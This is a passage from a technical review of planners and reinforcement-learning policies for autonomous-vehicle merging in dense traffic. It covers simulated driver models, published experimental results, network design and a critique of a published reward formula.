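driver's response to plan u = the response that maximises the driver's reward, given u

ego-vehicle's choice = the plan u that maximises the ego-vehicle's reward, given that response

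The program starts with a plan, works out the other driver's best response, and calculates how a small change to the plan would affect both that response and the ego-vehicle's reward. It uses this to adjust the plan, then repeats the process. In simulation, without being programmed to do so, the ego-vehicle merged in front of another driver to slow them down, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first. Ten people then drove against the planner in a driving simulator, and their behaviour shifted in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

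The leader has a built-in advantage in this model. If the other driver's penalty is 1 for braking and 100 for a collision, the best response to any committed merge is to brake, so the planner predicts that every driver will yield. But a driver looking at a phone will not work out a best response. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a version in which the car does not merge if it senses that the driver is distracted. Drivers also differ in how selfish or altruistic they are, which the thesis *Learning and control for interactions in mixed human-robot environments* measures as Social Value Orientation. The thesis also combines game-theoretic planning with belief-state planning.

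### Several reactions to every candidate

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) combines a detailed learned forecast with probing. Like the controller of Bae and colleagues, its controller draws many random control sequences and forecasts how the other cars will react to them. The forecast is "ego-conditioned", meaning that it takes the ego-vehicle's candidate motion as an input. It comes from a small version of SMART, a network that generates traffic one short movement at a time, much as a language model generates text one word at a time.

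For each candidate, the network generates several possible futures, each with a probability. The follower may yield in one and keep going in another. The planner estimates the collision probability at each step and adds it to the cost, with a large extra penalty if the probability exceeds a set threshold. It then averages the candidates, weighting each by exp(−(S − S_min)/β), where S is the candidate's cost, S_min is the lowest cost, and β sets how strongly the average favours low-cost candidates. To save computation, the planner groups similar candidates and runs the network once per group.

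Probing emerges from how the planner scores candidate manoeuvres. If the ego-vehicle hangs back, the forecast remains split between the follower yielding and not yielding, which spreads the risk over much of the road. If the ego-vehicle moves over assertively, the simulated follower soon either slows or does not, and the probabilities shift towards one outcome. Manoeuvres that reduce the uncertainty can therefore score better.

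Mustafa and colleagues tested the planner in the nuPlan simulator, with 20 runs per scenario and other drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative. They compared it with four planners that use the same network and sampling method, so the planners differ only in how they treat other drivers' reactions.

| Forecast used by the planner | Merges completed, adjacent lane | Collisions, on-ramp | Deadlocks, left turn across traffic |
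|---|---|---|---|
| Several reactions to each candidate, with probabilities updated along the way | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| The same forecast whatever the ego-vehicle does | 37.5% | 10% | 15% |
| Reactions to the previously chosen plan only | 56.25% | 25% | 10% |
| The single most likely reaction to each candidate | 62.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Several reactions, with fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 15% | 30% |

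On the ramp, all three simpler reaction models led to more collisions than the fixed forecast. They overestimated how readily the approaching driver would yield. A reaction model can therefore keep the car from freezing but make it more dangerous, particularly if the model considers only the most likely reaction, as in SGAN+MPC.

The samples are too small for precise comparisons. With 20 runs and no collisions, the true collision rate could still plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. The merge rates of 37.5 and 56.25 per cent are also impossible with 20 runs, although 16 runs could produce them. The paper gives no computing times, so it is unclear whether the planner can run fast enough in a car.

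*Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model-free policy trained with forecasts as extra observations. A generative network produces a plausible 2-second trajectory for the car ahead in each lane, and the policy receives the distances to those cars after one and two seconds. *Conduite autonome* (Adrien, 2026), a September 2026 article about this work on the French site Techno-Science, describes a virtual car that considers several possible reactions from nearby drivers before it acts, but the program in the paper does not compare drivers' reactions to alternative ego manoeuvres. Its forecasts also leave out the follower in the target lane, whose reaction decides a dense merge.

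The forecasts still reduced collisions. The collision rate was 0.1 per cent with the full system, 2.6 per cent without the trajectory forecasts, and 3.4 per cent when Fang and colleagues also removed a component that suggests lane changes. But this was motorway driving at an average of 159 kilometres per hour. Even in the test with added traffic, cars were about 100 metres apart, based on 1,329 cars per hour in each lane and the simulated drivers' desired speed of 130 kilometres per hour. When there was no acceptable gap, the policy waited for one. An average forecast error of 4.4 metres matters little at that spacing, but it is longer than a car in the merging scene.

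### Choosing between a reaction model and a learned policy

Some of these planners need more computation than others. Bouton and colleagues argued in 2019 that game-theoretic planners, and those based on inverse reinforcement learning, are generally too slow to run in a car once more than two road users are involved. Network forecasts scale better because one pass covers all the cars. Bae and colleagues' planner took less than 0.2 seconds per decision, within a 0.4-second control step. But it had to forecast up to seven steps for each of 32 candidates, whereas a trained policy needs a single pass through its network. More candidates or more reactions per candidate require more computation, though a graphics processor can handle many of them in parallel.

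Errors in the reaction model are harder to fix with better hardware. If the model underestimates how readily other drivers yield, the car freezes, and if it overestimates this, the car pulls out in front of someone who keeps going. Training on recordings of human traffic can lead to overestimates, because people tend to merge in front of drivers who already look willing to yield. In the recordings, the driver behind therefore usually brakes after a merge. The network may learn that merging makes drivers brake, when the braking is partly due to people's choice of whom to merge in front of. Replanning several times a second limits the damage only while the car can still move back.

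A planner's clearest advantage is that engineers can set explicit limits and inspect its plans. They can raise the minimum distance between cars from half a metre to a metre without retraining anything. After a bad merge, they can compare the reaction the planner predicted with what the driver did, whereas a model-free policy usually gives them no forecast to check. But the planner applies its limits to forecast positions, so if the forecast is wrong, a plan that meets the limits can still lead to a collision. And if the forecast comes from a neural network, engineers can see in the log what it predicted but not why.

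Supporters of planning can object that a model-free policy also depends on a driver model, the one in its training simulator. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) trains policies in motorway traffic where the other cars follow different learned models of human behaviour. It argues that how well a model imitates people is not the same as how useful it is for training.

Planners and model-free reinforcement learning both depend on a model of other drivers, but they use it differently. A planner has to run its model in the car for every candidate trajectory within a fraction of a second. Reinforcement learning uses its model in a simulator, which can be slow and complicated, and training can mix many kinds of driver so that the policy does not rely on one. However, if drivers in a new city yield less, engineers can replace a planner's forecasting network and keep the rest, whereas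 a policy may need retraining.

The early Honda studies do not show which approach handles real drivers better. Saxena and colleagues compared their policy with SGAN+MPC, which succeeded more often but took longer to merge. However, Bae and colleagues had trained their forecasting network on simulated drivers of the same type as those in their tests, so its forecasts had never been tested against human drivers' decisions to yield.

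## Simulating drivers who may or may not yield

Training needs some simulated drivers who yield and some who don't. If none yield, every attempt to merge fails, and the policy learns to stay in its lane. It never learns when to back off if all of them yield, because pushing in always works. The two kinds of driver must also behave differently early enough for the ego-vehicle to react. If they behave the same until the cars touch, the policy can base its decision only on how often drivers yield on average.

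Engineers usually build simulated drivers from two rules that traffic researchers developed for other purposes, one for following the car in front and one for changing lanes. Neither rule makes a driver slow down for a car that is still in the next lane, so engineers have to add that behavior.

### Following the car in front

The Intelligent Driver Model calculates a driver's acceleration from the speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the closing speed Δv, which is positive when the driver is catching up. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, proposed this formula:

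acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the driver's desired speed, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable rate of braking. The driver's desired gap at that moment, s*, consists of a minimum gap s₀, the distance covered during a time headway T, and a margin that grows with the closing speed. On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes, and the driver accelerates towards v₀.

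Suppose a driver is travelling at 3 metres per second and would like to do 5, with a minimum gap of 1 metre, a headway of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. If the car in front has the same speed, the desired gap is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 metres. With that car 2.7 metres ahead, the acceleration is

1.5 × [1 − 0.13 − (2.5/2.7)²] = 0.02

so the driver holds speed. Now suppose the ego-vehicle is in the next lane, with its rear bumper 2.0 metres ahead of the driver's front bumper. If the simulator treats the ego-vehicle as the car in front, the result is

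1.5 × [1 − 0.13 − (2.5/2.0)²] = −1.04

and the driver brakes at about 1 metre per second squared. To make a driver yield, the simulator only has to change which car the formula treats as the leader.

The driver stops braking after settling 2.7 metres behind the ego-vehicle's rear bumper. If the ego-vehicle keeps pace with the traffic, the gap in the left lane grows only to 3.4 metres, which is too short for a 4-metre car. The ego-vehicle has to drop back as well, which makes the driver brake again. If the ego-vehicle is 1 metre per second slower than the driver and still 2 metres ahead, the driver brakes at 2.9 metres per second squared (with b set to 2). A policy in this traffic therefore has to learn to control its speed as well as to edge over.

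These drivers follow unusually closely. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, list settings for normal, timid and aggressive drivers. At 3 metres per second, their normal driver keeps a gap of about 6.5 metres and their aggressive driver about 4 metres. Gaps of 2.7 metres require settings beyond those for the aggressive driver.

The evidence for the formula also comes from a different problem, traffic jams recorded on German motorways, where Treiber and colleagues found that it reproduced how congestion forms and spreads. Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, point out that common simulators for testing automated vehicles use models of this kind, although these models were not designed for negotiating a merge.

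### Why the standard lane-change rule stays put

MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes", uses the same acceleration formula to decide whether a driver should change lanes. The program calculates each affected driver's acceleration with and without the change. The driver changes lanes if two conditions hold, which *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) gives in compact form:

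own gain + p × neighbours' gain > threshold

braking of the new follower ≤ safe limit

A driver's gain is their acceleration after the lane change minus their acceleration without it. The neighbours are the drivers directly behind in the old and new lanes, and the politeness factor p sets how much their gains and losses count. Kesting and colleagues put the safe limit at about 4 metres per second squared.

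Suppose the ego-vehicle drives by this rule at 3 metres per second, with the same settings as the drivers around it and with p and the threshold at zero. Its rear bumper must be at least 1.3 metres ahead of the new follower, or the follower would have to brake harder than the limit. The ego-vehicle gains from changing lanes only if the car in front in the new lane is more than 2.7 metres away, the distance it already has in its own lane. Including its own length of 4 metres, the ego-vehicle needs a gap of 8 metres, about three times what the left lane offers. If the engineer drops the requirement to gain from the change because the car has to turn left, the safe limit alone still requires more than 5.3 metres.

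Saxena and colleagues tried these two rules as a baseline for their policy. The rule-based car rarely began a lane change, so they left it out of their results. Raising the politeness factor would not help, because it describes the driver who wants to change lanes, not the one behind the gap.

### Yielding by chance

Saxena and colleagues defined a driver's cooperativeness as the probability that the driver decides to slow down at each 0.2-second step while another car is in the driver's field of view.

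A simulated driver's field of view is as wide as the driver's own lane, give or take 15 centimetres. If lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the ego-vehicle is in the middle of its lane, its side is 85 centimetres from the line. Assuming that drivers notice the nearest edge of a car, the ego-vehicle must move over by about 70 centimetres to a metre before the follower can respond. This takes 1.4 to 2 seconds at a sideways speed of half a metre per second. Signalling or waiting in its own lane has no effect, so the policy has to learn to move partly into the follower's lane.

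The repeated draws also make persistence effective. A driver with a cooperativeness of only 0.1 has a 41 per cent chance of braking at least once within a second, and a 79 per cent chance within three. The driver may speed up again at the next step, but if the ego-vehicle stays by the line, any driver with a cooperativeness above zero will eventually brake. A real driver who has decided to keep others out may well stick to that decision, though.

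Even uncooperative drivers yield to a car directly in front of them. A policy can learn to exploit this by moving the ego-vehicle far enough into the lane that the driver behind will brake.

In some experiments, half of the cars also alternated between their normal desired speed and a desired speed of zero, to imitate stop-and-go traffic. When one of these cars stops while the car ahead continues at 3 metres per second, the gap between them grows by 3 metres each second. The policy can then merge into the gap without anyone yielding, as human drivers often do in a jam. It must also handle the gap closing when the stopped car sets off again.

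### Yielding by arrival time

In the ramp study, Bouton and colleagues made yielding depend on who would reach the merge point first. Each main-road driver estimates both cars' arrival times by assuming constant speeds, then yields if

ego-vehicle's time to the merge point < c × driver's own time

where c is the driver's cooperativeness. To yield, the driver applies the Intelligent Driver Model as though the ego-vehicle were already in front. Otherwise the driver ignores the ego-vehicle until it has passed the merge point.

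Suppose a driver is 10 metres from the merge point and travelling at 5 metres per second, so 2 seconds away, while the ego-vehicle is 6 metres away at 4 metres per second, so 1.5 seconds away. The driver yields if c is above 0.75. If values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one driver in four yields. If the ego-vehicle speeds up to 6 metres per second, its time falls to 1 second and half of the drivers yield. If it stops short of the merge point, its arrival time is infinite and no driver yields. This rule therefore favours approaching quickly, unlike the rule used by Saxena and colleagues, under which it is better to linger at the line.

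With c fixed, the positions and speeds determine the driver's behaviour. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (2021) extends the rule to several merging cars, with each driver considering the one with the closest arrival time.

*Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (Li, Isele and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler scheme for an intersection. Each driver is conservative or aggressive with equal probability. Conservative drivers yield with probability 0.9 and aggressive ones with probability 0.1, and the simulator draws this decision once per run. Aggressive drivers also prefer higher speeds and shorter gaps, so a policy can learn something about a driver's likely response before it tries anything. The other two schemes were not designed to allow this.

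### What it is worth to know who will yield

In their ramp study, Bouton and colleagues measured how much a policy gains from information about drivers' cooperativeness. For each run, they placed 10 to 14 cars, each 4 metres long, at random on a 150-metre main road. The cars started at about 5 metres per second, with desired speeds of 4, 5 or 6 metres per second and cooperativeness spread evenly between 0 and 1. Traffic ran for 10 to 20 seconds before the ego-vehicle appeared on the ramp, and cars that reached the end of the road re-entered at the start. The ego-vehicle made a decision every half second and had 50 seconds to reach a point 50 metres past the merge. Bouton and colleagues counted running out of time as freezing.

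The ego-vehicle sensed the exact positions and speeds of up to four nearby cars. One learned policy had only this information, a second also received each driver's true cooperativeness, and a third received an estimate of it instead. All three trained in sparser traffic first, because a policy that started in dense traffic learned to stand still.

The estimate is a probability θ that a driver is fully cooperative. After each step, a filter predicts the driver's new position and speed twice, once with c = 1 and once with c = 0, and compares both predictions with what the ego-vehicle observes:

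new θ = L₁θ / [L₁θ + L₀(1 − θ)]

L₁ and L₀ measure how well the observation fits the cooperative and uncooperative predictions. Bouton and colleagues used normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 metre for position and 1 metre per second for speed. Without this allowance for error, a single observation would be enough to tell whether a driver is cooperative, because the simulated drivers follow their rule exactly.

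Suppose θ is 0.5 and the driver is travelling at 5 metres per second. A cooperative driver would brake at 2 metres per second squared, reaching 4 metres per second after half a second and covering 2.25 metres. An uncooperative one would hold speed and cover 2.5 metres. If the observation matches the cooperative prediction exactly, then

L₁/L₀ = exp[(1² + 0.25²)/2] = 1.70

and θ rises to 1.70/2.70, or 0.63. After three such steps it is 0.83. If the prediction for a cooperative driver is braking at only 1 metre per second squared, and the driver does exactly that, one step raises θ from 0.50 to 0.53, and three steps raise it to 0.60. Gentle yielding is therefore hard to recognise with this filter. When the driver would reach the merge point first, both predictions are the same and θ does not change, so the ego-vehicle has to approach assertively to learn anything.

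The filter is also inaccurate for drivers in the middle of the range. A driver with c = 0.6 ignores an ego-vehicle that would arrive in three quarters of the driver's time, which lowers θ. The same driver would yield if the ego-vehicle sped up enough to arrive in half the driver's time.

Bouton and colleagues compared the learned policies with Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that simulates many sequences of its own actions and chooses the most promising first action. The planner used the simulator's exact rules, with different assumptions about how cooperative other drivers were. The researchers tested each method in 1,000 runs.

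| Method | Information or assumption about other drivers | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Positions and speeds only | About 2% | Almost as fast as the fastest method, few time-outs |
| Learned policy | Estimated cooperativeness | About 0.6% | Similar |
| Learned policy | True cooperativeness | About 0.6% | Similar |
| Tree search | Everyone has c = 1 | Well above 1% | Fastest |
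| Tree search | Everyone has c = 0.5 | Well above 1% | In between |
| Tree search | Everyone has c = 0 | Well above 1% | Slowest, most time-outs |
| Tree search | True cooperativeness | None | Slower than the learned policies, many time-outs |

Using the estimate reduced collisions from about 20 to about 6, as few as with the true values. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but 1,000 runs are too few to tell whether the estimate works quite as well as the true values. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to 0.3 per cent.

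Tree search with the true values was the safest method, but a car on a real road couldn't use it because drivers' cooperativeness is hidden and their behaviour follows no known formula. Bouton and colleagues attribute its time-outs to the half-second limit on computation. Wrong assumptions about yielding hurt performance whether they overestimated or underestimated cooperation, and even the planner that assumed nobody would yield had many collisions. This planner may aim for the space behind a car that it predicts will clear the merge point, then hit that car when the car slows to let the ego-vehicle in.

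Missing information harmed the learned policy much less. Bouton and colleagues suggest that its network learned to infer cooperativeness by itself. The network can do this only to a limited extent, because it sees a single snapshot of positions and speeds and has no memory of earlier steps. But a snapshot can show that a driver is moving more slowly than the car ahead and has left a longer gap, and these cues may be enough.

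The traffic was also looser than "dense" suggests. With 10 to 14 cars on 150 metres, the average gap was between 7 and 11 metres, although some gaps were under 2 metres. The ego-vehicle could probably complete some merges without anyone yielding, so these results are weaker evidence about traffic in which every gap is shorter than a car.

### How often people let a merging car in

The closest measurement comes from a congested motorway on-ramp in China. In *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) extracted 1,077 merges from about 95 minutes of overhead video and classed 789 (73 per cent) as courteous and 288 as rude. Halfway across the line, the merging car was about 5 to 7 metres from the cars ahead and behind. These distances appear to be measured between the cars' centres, which would leave roughly 0.5 to 2.5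 metres between bumpers.

The 73 per cent is the share of merges labelled courteous, not the probability that a driver yields when someone wants to merge. A merge counts as rude if a car behind overtakes the merging car after the merging car's front wheel crosses the line and before it is halfway across. Anything earlier is ignored, including refusals that kept someone from crossing the line. Drivers also choose whom to merge in front of, which raises the courteous share. The label depends only on the order of the cars, so a driver who braked to let someone in, one who braked to avoid a crash and one who already had a long gap ahead all count as courteous. *Modeling Gap Acceptance at Freeway Merges* (Lee, 2006) separates these cases into cooperative, forced and normal merges.

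The figure lies within the simulated ranges, but these run from 0 to 1, so almost any result would. Under the arrival-time rule, 73 per cent of drivers yield only if the ego-vehicle needs 27 per cent of the time that they need to reach the merge point. In the simulation by Saxena and colleagues, a driver with a cooperativeness of 0.12 has a 73 per cent chance of braking at least once in two seconds. If values are spread evenly, 88 per cent of drivers are above that level. This does not prove that the simulated drivers are too generous, because braking for one step of 0.2 seconds is much less than letting a car in.

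Human yielding also has patterns that a fixed number per driver cannot reproduce. In *Driver Turn-Taking Behavior in Congested Freeway Merges*, Cassidy and Ahn studied four merges in northern California and Toronto and found that queued cars from the ramp and the main road entered in a nearly fixed ratio, however fast the queue was moving. If drivers take turns, someone who has just let a car in is unlikely to let in a second, while the driver behind someone who refused is more likely to yield. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in the rude merges, where the driver behind the one who pushed past slowed steadily to leave a gap. In both merging simulations, one driver's refusal does not affect the next driver's cooperativeness.

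Where the merge happens also matters, since rude merges on the Chinese ramp were more common near its end. In the simulation by Saxena and colleagues, the other drivers ignore how much road the ego-vehicle has left, so a policy trained there cannot learn whether an early attempt would meet less resistance.

*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) includes human data from a simplified merging task. Drivers were more likely to go first the further ahead they were projected to be at the merge point. For the same projected lead, a driver approaching faster was less likely to go first. The arrival-time rule captures the advantage of being ahead but not this effect of speed, because speed affects the rule only through arrival times.

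Drivers can also get out of the way by changing lanes. Holley and colleagues found that 3.3 per cent of drivers behind a merging car did so in recordings of American and German motorway ramps. Drivers in the ramp simulation cannot do this because it has only one main lane, but the omission matters little if so few people change lanes.

### What the hand-written drivers leave out

Drivers negotiate a merge by indicating, looking at each other, waving someone in or flashing their headlights, as well as by positioning their cars. The simulated drivers neither send nor respond to these signals. A policy trained among them can influence other drivers only through the car's movement, and it will not recognize a driver's wave. It may edge over when indicating and waiting a few seconds would have been enough.

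Simulated drivers at worst ignore the ego-vehicle, but real drivers sometimes close a gap on purpose when they see someone about to enter it. An engineer could add this behaviour to the Intelligent Driver Model by reducing the headway when the ego-vehicle approaches. In the earlier example, cutting the headway from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds shrinks the gap from 2.7 to 1.4 metres. Without such drivers, training never exposes the policy to gaps that close because the ego-vehicle moved towards them.

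Irritation is also missing, and its effects are not obvious. Kesting and colleagues model the frustration of drivers who have been in a jam for several minutes by lengthening their headway by up to 80 per cent, because measurements show that people leave larger time gaps in congestion. For the driver in the example, who averages 3 metres per second but wants to do 5, the gap would grow from 2.7 to 3.2 metres. Their model does not cover a driver who has just let in two cars and is angry at a third.

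Drivers simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model also react instantly, while Kesting and colleagues put human reaction time at about one second. If the ego-vehicle enters the lane 2 metres ahead of a driver and 2 metres per second slower, a driver who reacts immediately can avoid a collision with moderate braking, but one who takes a second to react will have closed the gap before braking. Training with simulated drivers who react instantly can therefore teach a policy to cut in too closely.

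Driving customs differ from place to place, so one set of rules cannot represent them all. In the recordings studied by Holley and colleagues, 7.8 per cent of German drivers changed lanes for a merging car, compared with 2.3 per cent of American drivers, though the roads also differed. Neither merging simulation includes motorcycles. Where motorcyclists ride between lanes, they use the same space that the ego-vehicle enters when it edges over.

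More lifelike drivers would not necessarily produce a better policy. In the motorway experiments of *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, a policy trained among Intelligent Driver Model drivers earned an average reward of 26.9 when tested among the same type of driver. Policies trained among five other driver models all earned more in those tests, although drivers from three of those models had crash rates of 45 to 63 per cent. Drivers who accelerated and steered at random crashed even more, and training among them worked poorly. Difficult traffic seems to help as long as it is orderly enough to learn from. This is a reason to include some drivers who close gaps or react late, even if they are rare on real roads.

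## Designing and training the merging policy

Saxena and colleagues trained a small policy. Their paper describes its inputs, network, action limits and form of reward, which is most of what an engineer would need to rebuild it. The paper omits the reward weights, the exact dead-end term, the discount factor and the training settings, so the engineer would have to look for these in the public code or tune them again.

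### What the network receives

Every 0.2 seconds, the network receives a grid that describes the traffic around the ego-vehicle. The grid has three rows, one for the ego-vehicle's lane and one for the lane on either side. Each row has 101 cells and covers 50 metres ahead and 50 metres behind, so a cell is about 1 metre long. Four channels record whether a car occupies each cell and that car's relative speed, relative sideways position and relative heading. The grid therefore contains 4 × 3 × 101 = 1,212 numbers.

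Nine more numbers describe the ego-vehicle itself:

- the distance to the dead end
- whether the ego-vehicle is in the target lane
- its sideways offset from the centreline of that lane
- its heading relative to that lane
- its speed, acceleration and steering angle
- the two control values from the previous step

The grid stays the same size however many cars are nearby. With 4-metre cars and gaps averaging 1.75 metres, about 50 cars fit within its range. But 1-metre cells are coarse for this traffic. A gap that grows from 2.7 to 3.2 metres may not change which cells are occupied, so the policy has to rely on relative speeds to detect that the gap is opening.

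The alternative is a fixed list of the nearest cars. In their ramp study, Bouton and colleagues list four: the car ahead of the ego-vehicle, the car just behind the merge point, and the two cars that would be ahead of and behind the ego-vehicle if it were already on the main road. With the ego-vehicle's own motion, the list is about a dozen numbers. It gives exact positions and needs a much smaller network, with about 3,000 parameters. If fewer than four cars are in range, the program repeats information to fill the list. A list works well on a ramp, where there is one place to merge, but on a street with several gaps, the rule that selects the cars also determines which gap the policy can choose.

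Both designs give the network information about only the present moment. An engineer could also supply the last few grids, or use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Either would let the policy account for how a driver responded a second ago, but would make the network larger and training slower.

### The network

The first layer is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters at every position along the road. A filter that detects a widening gap 10 metres ahead can therefore also detect one 10 metres behind. Each of the 32 filters covers all three lanes and 9 cells, or roughly one car and the gaps in front of and behind it. The filters move 4 cells at a time, which gives 24 positions and 24 × 32 = 768 outputs. Two ordinary layers of 64 units each follow.

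Saxena and colleagues use an actor-critic design. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic is a value network, which estimates future reward and is needed only during training. The two networks can share their early layers, but Saxena and colleagues found training more stable when they kept those layers separate.

The paper reports around 120,000 parameters, which helps check a reconstruction of the network. If the nine ego features are joined to the 768 filter outputs, the layers up to the second 64-unit layer have 57,440 parameters. Two separate copies of these layers, plus the final layers of the actor and the critic, have about 119,000, which agrees with the published figure. A shared network would have about half as many.

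### Jerk, steering rate and the vehicle model

At each step, the policy sets jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, between −4 and 2 metres per second cubed. It also sets the steering rate, up to 0.4 radians per second (23 degrees per second) in either direction. Setting acceleration and steering angle directly could make them jump at every step, which would be uncomfortable for passengers.

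The simulator converts these controls into motion with a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one:

dx/dt = v cos(ψ + β)

dy/dt = v sin(ψ + β)

dψ/dt = (v/l_r) sin β

dv/dt = a

β = arctan[l_r tan δ / (l_f + l_r)]

x and y are the coordinates of the car's centre, ψ is the car's heading, v its speed, a its acceleration and δ the angle of its front wheels. The distances from the centre to the front and rear axles are l_f and l_r. β is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre moves.

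Suppose both axles are 1.3 metres from the centre and the car travels at 3 metres per second with its wheels straight. If it steers left at the maximum rate, it moves sideways by just over a centimetre in the first step. After one second, it has moved about half a metre and points 13 degrees to the left. Straightening the wheels takes another second, during which the car keeps turning. The policy therefore has to begin each sideways movement, and each retreat, well before the result is visible.

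The jerk limit also lengthens an emergency stop. From a steady 3 metres per second, a car needs about 2.4 metres to stop if its braking can only build up at 4 metres per second cubed, compared with 1.1 metres if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared immediately. The difference matters when the gaps are shorter than 3 metres. The ramp policy avoids the problem because two of its seven actions set the acceleration immediately, one to −4 metres per second squared and the other to zero. The remaining five change the acceleration by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

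Continuous actions are a reasonable but not necessary choice for the merging policy. Saxena and colleagues argue that smooth driving would require too many discrete actions, but 11 levels each of jerk and steering rate give a manageable 121 combinations, and a network that chooses the two levels separately needs only 22 outputs. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) reports that discrete actions improved performance on continuous control tasks, particularly those with many controls.

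A policy can also leave low-level control to a planner. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) compares this arrangement with direct control, using policies trained at intersections. On a motorway merge, without retraining, the policy that controlled the car directly failed completely because its commands did not suit the new road layout. Systems with a predictive controller merged flawlessly in light to moderate traffic, though speed adjustments learned at intersections could interfere with the controller's search for a good moment to merge. Because that traffic had gaps, the result is weaker evidence about merges in which another driver has to make room.

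### Choosing actions from a Beta distribution

During training, the policy has to vary its actions to discover better ones, so the network outputs a probability distribution for each control and the program draws a value from it. The distribution is usually normal, which means it is unbounded, whereas jerk and steering rate are bounded.

Suppose the program draws the jerk from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Almost a third of the draws exceed the limit of 2. If the program draws 2.8, the car carries out 2, but the learning rule adjusts the network as though the car had carried out 2.8. *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chou, Maturana and Scherer, 2017) shows that this mismatch biases learning when actions are bounded, and proposes replacing the normal distribution with a Beta distribution.

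A Beta distribution covers only the values between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

u^(p−1) × (1 − u)^(q−1)

where u is the value drawn and p and q are positive numbers supplied by the network. The mean is p/(p + q). For jerk, the simulator stretches the range from 0–1 to −4–2:

jerk = −4 + 6u

With p = 2 and q = 4, the mean of u is one third and the mean jerk is −4 + 6/3 = −2 metres per second cubed. The standard deviation of the jerk is about 1.1, so the car usually brakes harder but sometimes takes a different action. With p = 20 and q = 40, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation falls to about 0.4. The network can become more consistent as it learns, without ever producing an impossible action.

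Saxena and colleagues train their policy with proximal policy optimisation. In experiments by Chou and colleagues, the Beta distribution led to faster learning and higher scores with two other training algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2021) pairs it with proximal policy optimisation.

The final layer keeps p and q positive with the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which equals 0.69 when its input is zero. When p and q are both below 1, the distribution is concentrated at its two ends, so a new network would mostly choose extreme jerk and steering. Adding 1 to both outputs prevents this. But equal values of p and q still give a mean jerk of −1, because the permitted range is not centred on zero. An untrained car that starts at 3 metres per second would typically stop in two or three seconds. Starting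 with p = 4 and q = 2 gives a mean jerk of zero.

### The reward, term by term

At each step, the program receives

reward = −λ₁ |speed − desired speed| − λ₂ |offset| − λ₃ |heading| × L − λ₄ × jerk − λ₅ × steering rate + L + f(dead end)

L is 1 when the ego-vehicle is in the target lane and 0 otherwise, and the five λ values are weights.

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| Speed | Penalises driving slower or faster than desired |
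| Offset | Penalises distance from the centreline of the target lane, wherever the car is |
| Heading | Penalises driving at an angle, but only in the target lane, so the car can turn towards the lane freely |
| Jerk and steering rate | Intended to discourage jerky driving |
| L | Adds 1 for every step in the target lane |
| f(dead end) | Rewards or penalises the car according to its lane and the distance left |

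The paper does not specify the function f. One candidate is a penalty inversely proportional to the remaining distance, as in the related planner by Bae and colleagues.

As printed, the jerk and steering terms do not discourage jerky driving. Neither has an absolute value, so with positive weights, a jerk of 2 incurs a penalty and a jerk of −2 earns an equal reward. A car that alternates between them at every step receives no net penalty. Leaving discounting aside, the jerk values in an episode add up to the total change in acceleration divided by 0.2 seconds, so the term depends only on the initial and final acceleration. The same applies to steering. The formula also appears without absolute values in Honda's patent application for the system, *Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Bae and colleagues, 2021). Since the stated purpose is passenger comfort, the formula is most likely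 missing its absolute value bars. An engineer can fix this by using the absolute value or the square of each quantity.

The offset term is an example of reward shaping, which guides how the car drives as well as specifying what it should achieve. It makes learning easier because the car receives a reward immediately for every movement towards the target lane, but it also penalises every retreat, even when retreating is right. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found shaping of this general kind in 13 of the 19 driving studies they reviewed. They recommend keeping the shaping terms separate from the true reward and reporting both scores.

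The reward also omits the effects on other drivers, so a merge that makes the follower brake gently scores the same as one that makes it brake as hard as possible. Knox and colleagues note that an outcome left out of the reward doesn't affect the score. On a public road, an engineer would want a term for the braking that the ego-vehicle causes.

### When crashing costs less than waiting

The printed formula has no collision penalty. A collision ends the episode, which punishes the car only if its remaining rewards would have been positive. If they would have been negative, crashing leaves the car with a higher total reward than continuing.

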